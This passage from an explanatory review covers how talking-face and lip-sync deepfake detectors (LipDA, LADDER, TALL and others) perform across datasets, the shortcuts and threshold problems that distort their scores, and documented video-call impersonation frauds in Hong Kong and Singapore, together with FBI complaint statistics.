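To train and test LipDA, She and colleagues built LipSync-A, which contains about 16,000 fakes from 15 generators. Eleven of the generators work from speech, including Wav2Lip, MakeItTalk and SadTalker, and the other four copy movement from another video. They trained the detector on only 2,312 of the fakes, from ten of the generators, and 1,614 real videos.

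| Test set | LipDA, picture only | LipDA with sound | SpeechForensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipSync-A | 0.978 | 0.994 | 0.948 |
| AVLips | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| TalkingHeadBench | 0.987 | 0.975 | 0.789 |

The figures are AUCs. AVLips is an easier test than it may seem, because both of its generators, Wav2Lip and MakeItTalk, were also in LipDA's training data.

Tests that removed parts of LipDA give some support to the idea behind it, because the lips and facial points worked much better together than either did alone. On AVLips, accuracy was 97.9% for the full system, 80.6% without the contrastive loss, 74.8% without the facial points and 53.5% without the lips.

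Whether LipDA measures coordination between lips and head is less certain. The 468 points cover the whole face, including the mouth, so *O<sub>p</sub>* contains more than head movement. Five frames also last only a fifth of a second, far less than a full swing of the head takes. And training can reduce the loss by using any difference between real and fake videos, including blurred lips. SyncNet's training avoided this problem by pairing real video with real sound from the wrong moment. An equivalent test for LipDA would pair real lips with real head movement from another moment, but She and colleagues report no such test.

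LipDA also needs a visible mouth and a moving head. It tends to fail when the speaker keeps still, looks down for long periods or has something in front of the face.

### Is the mismatch inherent?

She and colleagues call the mismatch an inherent limitation of current methods. An ideal generator would choose the lip movement *L* and head movement *H* together, given the audio *A* and the person's identity *I*. They argue that most systems divide the problem in two:

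$$P(L,H\mid A,I)\;\approx\;P(L\mid A,I)\,P(H\mid A,I)$$

Generating jaw and head movements with separate networks does not remove all coordination between them. If a speaker opens the jaw and nods when stressing a word, each network can learn to respond to the stress. The networks miss only the coordination that the sound and the speaker's identity do not explain.

Some generators produce head pose and facial movement together instead of separately. VASA-1 does this with a single diffusion model, and FacEDiT also generates both in one network. She and colleagues did not test either system.

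LipDA's results also do not follow the theory closely. SadTalker generates lips and head separately, so its videos should be among the easiest to detect. Yet LipDA's AUC on SadTalker was 0.84, the lowest among the ten generators it trained on. Its AUC on each of the other nine was at least 0.97 after rounding. The researchers attribute this to SadTalker's nearly motionless heads. This explanation is plausible, and if it is correct, a forger could weaken the cue by keeping the head still.

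LipDA was also less accurate on some recent systems outside its training data. Its accuracy was 95.5% on OmniSync, 88.2% on Wan-S2V, which generates the whole frame, and 78.8% on InfiniteTalk. These results are well above chance, so some of what it learned carries over to new generators. But the real videos in this test came from AVLips and the fakes from other sources, so differences in the footage may have affected the scores.

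The argument for checking whether head movements match speech is strongest for lip-sync editing, because the editor adds new words but keeps the head movements that went with the original ones. An editor can still reduce the mismatch by choosing or re-timing the footage, as Suwajanakorn and colleagues did to keep Obama's head still during pauses.

A developer could also train a generator against LipDA, whose code is public, as Prajwal and colleagues trained Wav2Lip against a network related to SyncNet. She and colleagues expect head coordination to be much harder to learn than lip-sync. They have not tried it, so the mismatch is better described as a weakness of many current generators than as a permanent one.

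### Naming the generator

Investigators may also want to know which program made a fake. LipDA has a second stage for this, which trains only on fakes. One part tracks how points on the face move, and another compares the lips with the sound. She and colleagues expected each type of generator to produce its own pattern of movement, such as the overly smooth motion they associate with variational autoencoders.

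LipDA's reported accuracy of 97.5% is for choosing among five families of generator, such as GANs and diffusion models, not for naming the exact program. It also appears to be an average of five separate yes-or-no decisions, one for each family, which makes a high score easier to reach. The published figures imply that LipDA put about 94% of videos in the right family. When She and colleagues retrained it to choose among all 15 generators, accuracy was 82.7%. The retrained version recognised every OmniSync video in the test, but only two-thirds of those from Wav2Lip and a third of those from TPSM, which copies movement from another video.

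A version of LipDA that received only the sound still scored 90.7% on the five-family test, which casts doubt on the explanation. A face generator normally leaves the soundtrack unchanged, so the sound should reveal very little about which generator made the face. The researchers most likely used different recordings or audio processing for different generators, and some of LipDA's success may come from recognising those differences.

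## Why detectors fail on new generators and ordinary video

Detection software tends to work well on videos made the same way as its training examples and much worse on others. Liu and colleagues designed the detector T-AVFD for singing, but they also tested it and several others on three sets of talking videos. The table gives the AUCs.

| Detector | FakeAVCeleb | AVLips | TalkingHeadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
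| EfficientViT | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| LipFD | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| AVAD | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| RealForensics | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| AVH-Align | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| T-AVFD | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Liu and colleagues classify FakeAVCeleb and AVLips as GAN-based, while most of the fakes in TalkingHeadBench come from diffusion models. LipFD and AVAD do no better than guessing on TalkingHeadBench, and EfficientViT does far worse.

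### What the training datasets contain

Five public datasets supply many of the lip-sync fakes that researchers use to train and test detectors.

| Dataset | Year | Real videos | Fake videos | Lip-sync generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | 2021 | 500 | about 19,500 | Wav2Lip |
| LAV-DF | 2022 | 36,431 | 99,873 | One |
| AV-Deepfake1M | 2023 | 286,721 | 860,039 | One |
| AVLips | 2024 | about 2,800 | 4,206 | Two to four |
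| PolyGlotFake | 2024 | 766 | 14,472 | Wav2Lip, VideoReTalking |

Wav2Lip is the most common generator in the older material. In *LADDER*, Chen and Xu (2026) found a Wav2Lip step in 15,872 of the fakes in their copy of FakeAVCeleb, about three-quarters of the total. Most of the rest are face swaps. AVLips also contains Wav2Lip videos, but sources disagree on what else it contains. She et al. count two types of generator, while Chen and Xu list four programs (Wav2Lip, TalkLip, SadTalker and MakeItTalk).

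A large dataset can have little variety. AV-Deepfake1M has 860,039 fakes, but a detector trained on it can learn the artifacts of only one lip-sync generator.

FakeAVCeleb also has only 500 real videos. *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* (2026) increases this to about 10,000 by adding, for each real video, 19 more from VoxCeleb2, the collection that FakeAVCeleb drew on.

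### Silence, file size and other shortcuts

A detector can score well on a dataset without learning anything about faces if its real and fake files differ in some accidental way. Researchers call such a difference a shortcut.

In *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024) found that fake clips in FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M start with about 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence. The silence is shorter than a single video frame, so no viewer would notice it, but a classifier that used only this silence separated real from fake clips with an AUC of about 0.98.

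Smeu and colleagues tested whether existing detectors relied on the silence by trimming it from the clips and rerunning them. Detectors that use the soundtrack got worse, so part of their earlier success had come from the silence. Someone making a fake for the internet could remove the silence with any audio editor.

The AVH-Align detector is trained only on real videos, so that it can't learn to treat silence as a sign of a fake. It takes features from AV-HuBERT, a network trained on speech and mouth movement together, and learns to match each moment of sound with the right moment of video. At test time, it counts a poor match as evidence of a fake.

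This protects against differences between the real and fake halves of the training set, including ones nobody has found yet. It does not make the detector work on every kind of real video, as AVH-Align's results on singing showed. The silence can still affect a test, so the pseudo-fakes paper trims it from both training and test videos.

File size, like silence, can serve as a shortcut. *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data* (2026) reports a strong link between file size, duration and the real or fake label in the data for the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge, and similar patterns in FakeAVCeleb. File size depends on how the video was encoded, so it can't show whether the person spoke the words.

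Most of the fakes in AVLips are edits of real videos in the same dataset. If researchers divide the videos at random, 67% of the test videos have their source, or another fake made from that source, in the training set, so a detector might recognise the footage. Chen and Xu also checked for this problem and found that it had little effect, since keeping related videos in the same split changed the average AUC by at most 0.013.

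### TalkingHeadBench: high AUC, few fakes caught

*TalkingHeadBench* tests detectors on newer and more carefully selected fakes. It has six sets of videos animated from still photographs, one each from Hallo, Hallo2, LivePortrait, and EMOPortraits, and two from AniPortrait, driven once by audio and once by video. It also includes small test sets from Hallo3 and MAGI-1, a general video generator. The benchmark keeps 2,994 of nearly 8,000 videos.

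They then retrained seven detectors on the benchmark's own training videos and tested them on new people with familiar generators, on a generator left out of the training data, and on new people with an unfamiliar generator.

Each detector was also tested on how many fakes it caught when its threshold allowed only 1% or 0.1% of real videos to be flagged. A detector with a high AUC can still miss many fakes at these thresholds. In the test with familiar generators, DeepFake-Adapter had an AUC of 0.99 on audio-driven AniPortrait, but it caught 58% of the fakes at a false positive rate of 1% and only 6% at 0.1%.

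These numbers are compatible because AUC averages over all thresholds. Suppose a test has 500 real videos, and the detector scores one of them as more suspicious than 94% of the fakes. That video lowers the AUC by only 0.94/500, or about 0.002. But a false-positive limit of 0.1% allows no false alarms among 500 videos, so the threshold has to be above that video's score, and the detector then catches only the remaining 6% of fakes.

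The same arithmetic is a reason to distrust the 6%. These tests used 1,600 of the benchmark's 2,312 real videos, divided between training and testing, but the paper does not give the size of the real test set. Even a test set of all 2,312 would allow only two false alarms at a rate of 0.1%, and one with fewer than 1,000 would allow none, so one or two unusual real videos can decide the result.

DeepFake-Adapter's other scores suggest that this happened. When AniPortrait's audio-driven videos were left out of its training data, the share of them it caught at a 0.1% false positive rate rose from 6% to 83%. When the people in the videos were also new to it, the share was 16%. Leaving a generator out of training should not make a detector much better at spotting it. The paper also discusses limits of 0.01% and 0.001%, but with so few real videos, these limits all amount to allowing no false alarms.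 Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 real videos with no false alarms.

The figures at 1% are steadier. The table gives results for six of the detectors in the hardest test, which uses new people and an unfamiliar generator.

| Detector | Hallo2: AUC | Hallo2: caught at 1% | EMOPortraits: AUC | EMOPortraits: caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
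| DeepFake-Adapter | 0.98 | 88% | 0.98 | 70% |
| AltFreezing | 0.99 | 85% | 0.95 | 58% |
| TALL | 0.97 | 84% | 0.97 | 48% |
| LipFD | 0.89 | 57% | 0.91 | 30% |
| CADDM | 0.93 | 17% | 0.75 | 3% |
| HiFi-Net | 0.48 | 0% | 0.61 | 1% |

CADDM missed five out of six Hallo2 fakes despite a respectable AUC of 0.93. TALL had the best results overall and caught at least 99% of the fakes from Hallo and both versions of AniPortrait. Its average catch rate across the six sets fell from 99% with familiar generators to 93% with an unfamiliar one, and to 87% when the people were also new.

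Fakes from EMOPortraits, a system that copies movement from another video, were the hardest for TALL to detect. TALL confidently caught 188 of them when its training data included that generator, but missed 72 of those 188 when it did not. For LivePortrait, it missed 5 of 168. Unfamiliar generators therefore vary widely in difficulty, and a detector's result on one is a poor guide to its result on the next.

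Retraining on recent fakes helps. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the released version of LipFD had an AUC of 0.49 on this benchmark. After retraining, it scored between 0.87 and 0.99 on each generator, even when that generator was left out of training. Some of the gain may come from another shortcut, because the fakes in the six main sets all start from still photographs in the FFHQ collection, while the real videos come from two video datasets. Heat maps show that TALL sometimes relied on the background instead of the face, which caused some of its mistakes on EMOPortraits.

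### What removing the easy fakes does to the scores

TalkingHeadBench discarded about 63% of the videos generated for it. Curators first removed videos with visible faults, such as warped backgrounds or hair that stayed still as the head moved. They then ran four existing detectors on the rest and deleted any video that all four rated at least 90% likely to be fake.

This selection lowers the catch rates, so they do not describe the ordinary output of these generators. The curators removed about two-thirds of the audio-driven AniPortrait videos. If DeepFake-Adapter had caught every one of those, its catch rate at 0.1% over all the generated videos would have been 69% instead of 6%, though that is an upper limit.

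Human selection is still realistic, because a forger would also throw away the failures. Selection by detectors is harder to interpret, because it removes fakes that the four detectors catch easily and keeps ones that a different detector might catch easily. The paper doesn't name the four detectors or say how many fakes they removed. If the four were among the seven detectors in the final test, the selection may have put them at a disadvantage, although retraining would reduce the effect.

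The benchmark also has few videos from the newest systems, with only ten from Hallo3. TALL caught all ten, and the paper suggests that the best detectors have learned something fundamental about talking-face fakes. Ten videos are weak evidence for that, because a detector that catches 75% of fakes would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

### LADDER: some fake mouths move too much, others too little

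Chen and Xu's detector, LADDER, shows how a useful cue can fail on a new generator. Software locates 64 points around the lips in each frame, and LADDER analyses only how these points move up and down, not the pixels or the sound.

For each point, it measures the amplitude, which is the standard deviation of the height over one second. It then takes the difference between consecutive frames, the differences between those differences, and so on three times, and measures the spread at each stage:

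$$\sigma^{(k)} = \text{std}\big(\Delta^k y\big), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, 3$$

Here *y* is the height of the point, and Δ<sup>k</sup> means taking differences *k* times. These measures correspond roughly to position, speed, acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes.

Each round of differences shrinks slow movement and magnifies jitter. For example, a lip might move up and down twice a second, with a jitter one-tenth as large at ten times a second. At 25 frames a second, three rounds of differences reduce the slow movement to about 12% of its original size and make the jitter nearly seven times larger. The jitter is then more than five times as large as the real movement.

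Chen and Xu compared five lip-sync generators with real speech in LipSyncTIMIT, which has 202 real videos and 202 fakes from each generator. Wav2Lip's amplitude was 1.385 times that of real speakers. IP-LAP, a 2023 system that predicts lip landmarks from sound and then draws the mouth, had 0.686 times the real amplitude. VideoReTalking and the diffusion system Diff2Lip were close to real speech.

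A detector trained mostly on Wav2Lip learns to associate large mouth movements with fakes, so it rates IP-LAP's small movements as more natural than real speech. The exact ratios depend on the landmark software. A second program gave a narrower range of 0.78 to 1.07, but both programs showed some generators moving the mouth more than real speakers and others moving it less.

LADDER's trained network had an AUC of 0.988 on test videos from AVLips, its training dataset. The table shows what happened on LipSyncTIMIT.

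| Generator | Trained network, light compression | Trained network, heavy compression | Full LADDER, light compression | Full LADDER, heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Lip | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| VideoReTalking | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Diff2Lip | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| IP-LAP | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

An AUC of 0.33 on heavily compressed IP-LAP videos means the network usually gave the fake a lower suspicion score than the real video. A different network design would probably not have helped. Chen and Xu trained 15 versions, one for each combination of five designs and three sets of measurements, and all scored below chance on these videos.

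The full version of LADDER adds a second score, based on the ratio of the higher measures to the amplitude. This ratio was higher than in real speech for all five generators. IP-LAP moves the mouth too little but keeps its jitter, so its ratio of the last measure to the amplitude was 38% too high. The second score needs only real videos, to establish what is normal, and no fakes for training. By itself, it had an AUC of 0.89 on heavily compressed IP-LAP but 0.57 on Wav2Lip. Adding the two scores together raised IP-LAP's result only to 0.50, which is still chance level.

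Picking the cue by its performance on the training dataset, AVLips, would have led to a worse choice. Chen and Xu ranked five candidate cues by how well they worked on AVLips and by how much they helped on new data, LipSyncTIMIT. The two rankings were nearly opposite (a correlation of −0.9). Overall size of movement ranked second on AVLips but was the only cue that did harm on LipSyncTIMIT.

### Frame rate

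Chen and Xu also found a frame-rate shortcut in PolyGlotFake, which covers seven languages. Twenty-five frames last one second at 25 frames a second but 0.83 seconds at 30, and a mouth moves less between frames at the higher rate. LADDER's measurements therefore depend on the frame rate as well as on how the mouth moves.

Videos at 30 frames a second are 36 percentage points more common among real videos than fakes in French, but 77 points more common among fakes in Russian. A detector that learned to associate a high frame rate with real video would have an unearned advantage in French and a disadvantage in Russian. Chen and Xu found that accuracy followed this pattern across the languages, with a correlation of 0.69. With only seven languages, the correlation could be due to chance, but the measurements depend on frame rate regardless.

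Converting every trajectory to 25 frames a second lowered the correlation to 0.22 for the trained network. The conversion also removes fast movements that help identify fakes, so detection becomes somewhat less accurate. On lightly compressed LipSyncTIMIT videos, the average AUC fell by about 0.05.

The training data would never have revealed the problem, since almost 99% of FakeAVCeleb and 87.5% of AVLips run at 25 frames a second.

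### Compression, blur and low light

Social media sites compress uploads, and people repost copies of copies. Chen and Xu compared LADDER with two detectors that, unlike LADDER, use pixels. LIPINC-V2 compares images of the mouth across a video, and Xception is a general image-recognition network that they retrained on AVLips. The figures are average AUCs over the five generators.

| Condition | LADDER | LIPINC-V2 | Xception |
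|---|---|---|---|
| Light compression | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Heavy compression | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Strong blur | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Shrunk to a quarter of the size | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Strong low light | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Strong noise | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

LIPINC-V2 performs best on clean video. Blur removes the fine texture that pixel-based detectors rely on, but the landmark software can still find the lips, so LADDER performs almost as well as it does without blur. Heavy compression and noise hurt the performance of all three detectors. Noise makes the landmarks shake in both real and fake videos, which hides the jitter caused by the generator.

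A detector that works well on compressed fakes of one kind may not work well on those of another. LipForensics, the detector built on a lip-reading network, performed well on compressed face swaps and copied expressions in its developers' tests. But in Chen and Xu's tests on lip-sync fakes, its AUC was 0.63 with light compression and 0.55 with heavy compression.

### Why a threshold has to be reset

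AUC measures only how well a detector ranks fake videos above real ones. To label a video as fake, users also have to choose a score threshold, and that threshold may not suit new footage.

Chen and Xu set LADDER's threshold to flag 1% of real videos from its training dataset. At that threshold, LADDER flagged 15% of real LipSyncTIMIT videos with light compression and 26% with heavy compression. At the same threshold, a version trained on FakeAVCeleb flagged between 35% and 78% of the real videos in PolyGlotFake, depending on the language.

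The cause is a shift in the scores of real videos. LADDER's scoring gives real videos an average of 0 on the training dataset. On LipSyncTIMIT, they averaged 2.1 with light compression and 2.8 with heavy compression, so many more of them passed the old threshold.

A simple fix is to run the detector on a few real videos of the new kind, measure the average and spread of their scores, and set the threshold the same number of standard deviations above the new average as it was above the old one. With 20 real videos, this lowered the false positive rate to about 1% on LipSyncTIMIT and to 3.5% or less in every PolyGlotFake language.

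This stops most of the false alarms but does not make the fakes easier to recognise. After a reset with 50 real videos, LADDER caught 13% of lightly compressed Diff2Lip fakes and 2% of those from IP-LAP, despite an AUC of 0.79 on the IP-LAP fakes. The user also has to know that the 20 or 50 sample videos are real and resemble the video being checked. This is feasible for a broadcaster with its own archive but harder when the video's origin is unknown.

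### Fakes that circulated online

Laboratory datasets can only imitate the videos people share. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 964 fake and 1,072 real videos that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. Most users who submitted material directly were journalists, fact-checkers or members of the public using TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service. The full collection, which also includes audio and images, comes from 88 websites and contains 52 languages.

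The table compares the AUCs of freely available detectors on this set with their results on the datasets used in their original papers.

| Detector | Original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| StyleFlow | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| AVAD | 0.95 (FakeAVCeleb) | 0.58 |

The paper's abstract gives the average fall in AUC for video as 50%, but the figures for the first three detectors give about 41%. That percentage understates the loss because an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and measured from that baseline, the three detectors lost almost 90% of their advantage over chance.

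The best of six commercial video detectors was right 78% of the time. Its published scores imply that it caught 77% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 21% of the real videos. The next two were right 66% and 59% of the time.

Chandra and colleagues then retrained the free detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. GenConViT's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.82, and its accuracy reached 75%, close to the best commercial product. The researchers infer that the companies' advantage may come mainly from better training data. StyleFlow's AUC rose only to 0.56, so the design of the detector matters too.

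Accuracy was 31% lower on videos in which some faces were real and others fake than on other videos, probably because most detectors are built on the assumption that a video is either wholly real or wholly fake.

Deepfake-Eval-2024 covers many kinds of fake, and Chandra and colleagues give no separate score for talking faces. Its videos are also harder than average, since people submitted the ones they couldn't judge themselves. But the collection may be too easy in one respect, because the labellers used lip-sync as a main sign of authenticity. Under their guidelines, crisp lips that matched the sound perfectly counted as a sign of a real video, and lips only roughly in sync counted as a sign of a fake. The labellers could therefore have marked an excellent lip-sync edit as real unless a fact-checker had exposed it.

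This also weakens the paper's claim that detectors should be able to reach 90% accuracy. The claim is based on a second labeller disagreeing with the first on only 6.6% of videos, but two people who apply the same rule can make the same mistakes.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes and blinded tests of public detection websites, both of which confirm the gap. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) introduces a set of more than 50,000 clips, including some from TikTok and YouTube. Detectors that score up to 99.6% on FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset, do much worse on these clips.

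*Reality Perception Gap* (2026) tests 18 detectors on 10,000 videos processed to imitate repeated reposting. Seven of the detectors are built on vision-language models, which can describe images in words. Most of these seven label nearly every video real and miss most of the fakes, so newer and larger models have not solved the problem. *DF26* (2026) applies the same kind of test to videos of a single person speaking in public, made with current video generators, including four commercial ones.

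### When fakes are rare

Even a good detector, like a human viewer, flags more real videos than fake ones when fakes are rare. If 100 of a million videos were fake, a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real videos would flag 90 fakes and 9,999 real videos. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged videos would be fake.

In general, the share of flagged videos that are fake is

$$\frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F}$$

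where *p* is the share of all videos that are fake, *T* is the true positive rate and *F* is the false positive rate. The table applies this to the same million videos.

| Catch rate | False positive rate | Fakes caught | Real videos flagged | Share of flags that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 6% | 0.1% | 6 | about 1,000 | 0.6% |
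| 77% | 21% | 77 | about 210,000 | 0.04% |

A stricter threshold helps only if the detector still catches most of the fakes, which is why the third row, with DeepFake-Adapter's result on AniPortrait, is worse than the first. The last row uses the rates implied for the best commercial detector on Deepfake-Eval-2024. That detector would probably have a lower false positive rate on ordinary videos, because the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024 had already made somebody suspicious.

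Running a second detector on the flagged videos could greatly reduce false alarms. If it had the same rates as the first row and its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, 81 fakes and about 100 real videos would still be flagged. The actual gain would be smaller because heavy compression or poor light can cause errors in several detectors at once.

The same detector is much more useful when someone already has a reason to doubt a video. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, about 47% of the videos were fake. Among 1,000 videos with that share of fakes, a detector with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 423 fakes and about five real videos. The user would get those rates only with a detector that works on the generator in question and a threshold that suits the footage.

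## Impersonation, and checks that do not rely on spotting a fake

People on a suspicious video call rarely have detection software, and they judge faces badly while following a conversation. Checking whether the real person made the request, or where a video came from, is more reliable than examining the face. How well each check works depends on the kind of fake.

### What a face adds to a cloned voice

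A cloned voice is enough for a phone call, but an impersonator who can also fake a face can agree when the victim asks for video, which many people treat as proof of identity. In *Deepfake romance scam raked in $46 million from men across Asia*, Yeung reported for CNN that video calls convinced the victims of one fraud that their new love was real. Several familiar faces on a group call can also make an odd instruction look like a joint decision. According to Tech Monitor, the Hong Kong police superintendent Baron Chan said that an employee made huge transfers because the people in the meeting looked like the real people.

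Police and reporters gave these explanations after the event, so they don't show how many victims would have paid after a phone call. A face also gives the victim more flaws to notice, although in the first experiment by Groh and colleagues, adding the picture to the sound improved people's judgement only a little.

Three methods give an impersonator a talking face, and they allow different things.

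| Method | What moves the mouth | Can answer questions | Can turn the head on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded lip-sync | Speech prepared before the call | No | No |
| Live face swap | A person in front of a camera | Yes | Yes, perhaps with visible faults |
| Live speech-driven avatar | Speech produced during the call | Yes | Only if the operator can control the pose |

Live avatars are technically possible, since VASA-1 and Hallo-Live both start responding within about a second. But police do not identify a live speech-driven avatar in any of their accounts below.

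### Fraud by video conference

In January 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering company Arup received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the United Kingdom, inviting him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Fortune (2024) reported that he put aside his initial suspicions and sent $25.6 million (HK$200 million) in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

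Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that everyone else in the meeting was an imitation. The Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, describes the conference as a recording made from public video clips and voices. The employee therefore never had a conversation with the people on screen. The fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. According to The Standard, Chan told reporters that scammers often claim to be busy and leave right after giving instructions so that victims don't ask questions.

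It isn't clear whether the fraudsters used speech-driven synthesis. Arup confirmed only that "fake voices and images were used". Chan believed that the fraudster had downloaded videos and used AI to add fake voices. That could mean lip-sync editing, or real footage with a new soundtrack and unaltered mouth movements.

In a similar case in May 2024, an employee of a multinational trading company spent nearly half an hour in a video conference with a fake chief financial officer, who asked for nearly HK$4 million. Police again believed the suspect had altered public videos and played them during the meeting.

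The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) gives a more detailed timeline of a third case. On 24 March 2025, a finance director received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as his company's chief financial officer. A supposed lawyer then stressed secrecy and had him sign a non-disclosure agreement. The next day he joined a Zoom call with a fake chief executive, and the day after that he transferred more than US$499,000. He became suspicious only when the scammers asked for another US$1.4 million. He alerted his bank, and within a day police in Singapore and Hong Kong had withheld or seized the money. The police attribute the fake executives to "deepfake technology" without saying which kind.

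Singapore's best-documented case is from May 2026. A scammer posing as the Secretary to the Cabinet invited the victim to a Zoom meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong about the Straits of Hormuz. The other supposed participants included Singapore's president, Canada's foreign minister and representatives of the investment company BlackRock. At the end, a deepfake of Wong acknowledged the victim's attendance. The scammers could have prepared this personal message in advance. A fake lawyer then persuaded the victim to pay. Fintech News Singapore reported a loss of S$4.9 million.

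The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) lists faults in the footage police obtained. The speech did not match the speakers' lips, and all of it came from one Zoom account. The background was distorted, and the Zoom logo was partly hidden. Police concluded that the scammers had laid false speech over existing video, so at least some of the meeting involved poor lip-sync or none. Better talking-face software would have corrected the mismatch between speech and lips, but the victim paid anyway.

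A larger fraud in Singapore began with a WhatsApp call in April 2026. Someone posing as the chairman of a company's headquarters told the chief executive of a Singapore firm to fund an acquisition, and the firm transferred US$36.3 million over five days. The chief executive discovered the fraud by checking with the real chairman. Fintech News Singapore describes this as business email compromise, a type of fraud that long predates convincing fake faces.

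### The Hong Kong romance ring

A romance scam requires conversation, which a recording cannot provide. In October 2024, Hong Kong police broke up a ring that used deepfakes in online dating to lure victims into fake cryptocurrency investments. The Hong Kong government's *Regulation of productions involving artificial intelligence technologies* reports that the case involved more than HK$360 million (about US$46 million) and led to 27 arrests.

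The scam began with a text from a stranger who said she had added the wrong number, according to *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026). Victims later saw her on video calls. The Record's *Hong Kong police bust fraud ring that used face-swapping tech* reports that the method was face-swapping, so a real person's mouth and head movements probably drove the fake face. The victims had never met the woman they thought they saw, so they had no memory of her to compare with the fake.

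In Hong Kong's first detected case of this kind, a gang also used a face-swapping program, along with stolen identities, to apply for online loans between September 2022 and July 2023. The case involved HK$200,000, and police arrested nine people.

### What the FBI's figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893,346,472. That is 2.2% of the year's 1,008,597 complaints and 4.3% of its $20.9 billion in losses.

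"AI related" means only that the complaint mentions artificial intelligence. A complaint would count if the victim guessed that a voice was fake, or if an investment scam advertised an AI trading program. The FBI gives no separate figure for video or for speech-driven faces. The table shows the types of crime in which a talking face seems most useful.

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses | Share of all losses from this crime |
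|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

Investment fraud accounts for about 71% of the AI-related losses. Some fraudsters use generated videos and voices of celebrities or executives, but others use AI only to write messages to thousands of people. A case like Arup's would probably count as business email compromise, a category in which only 135 complaints mentioned AI that year.

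The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't mean that AI doubles losses, because investment fraud, which is unusually costly in general, makes up 19% of the AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints.

The true number of crimes involving AI could be much higher, because many victims don't report the crime or don't know that AI was used. But some people may have filed the same complaint twice. The breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints, and the FBI doesn't explain the difference. The label was new in 2025, so the figures can't show whether such crimes are becoming more common.

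The FBI also describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips don't fully match the voice, and coughs and sneezes don't match the picture. These applicants' usual aim seems to be access to a company's network, so the amount of money lost is a poor measure of the harm.

Other official counts are hard to compare with the FBI's. *Toronto Police Warn AI Scams Now Impersonate Banks and Telcos* (Blake, 2026) reports that about one in six of Toronto's roughly 17,000 fraud reports in 2026 involved AI-aided impersonation, a far higher share than in the FBI's data. Hong Kong police, who count only frauds that involve deepfakes, received three reports from January to November 2024. A Hong Kong legislator had cited a study that found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the first quarter of that year, but police recorded only one case in that quarter. Much of the difference between these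 figures probably comes from what each organisation counts.

### Political and reputational fakes

A political fake doesn't have to hold a conversation, so recorded lip-sync is enough. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated AI-generated videos of two Ukrainian lawmakers who appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. The videos drew about 130,000 views within two weeks, according to research by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, cited in gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many viewers believed the videos or changed their minds about the war.

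A fake can also gain credibility by repeating something the person really said. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of JD Vance Asking For 'Another Chance'* (2026) examines an AI-generated video in which the US vice president asks for "another chance" and admits that "things are bad". Vance really had asked for another chance at a summit, so a viewer who searched for the phrase could find what looked like confirmation.

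The South China Morning Post reported on fake videos that used the reputations of Hong Kong's chief executive, John Lee, and its financial secretary, Paul Chan, to sell investments. Police had counted 21 fake videos of officials or celebrities by November 2024, and platforms removed all of them. Nobody had reported losing money as a direct result, though victims might not trace a loss back to the video they first saw.

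Sexual images can also damage a reputation, even if they aren't convincing. From early November 2024, blackmailers in Hong Kong emailed crudely altered pornographic pictures to more than a hundred people. None of the recipients had paid by mid-December.

### Real footage dismissed as fake

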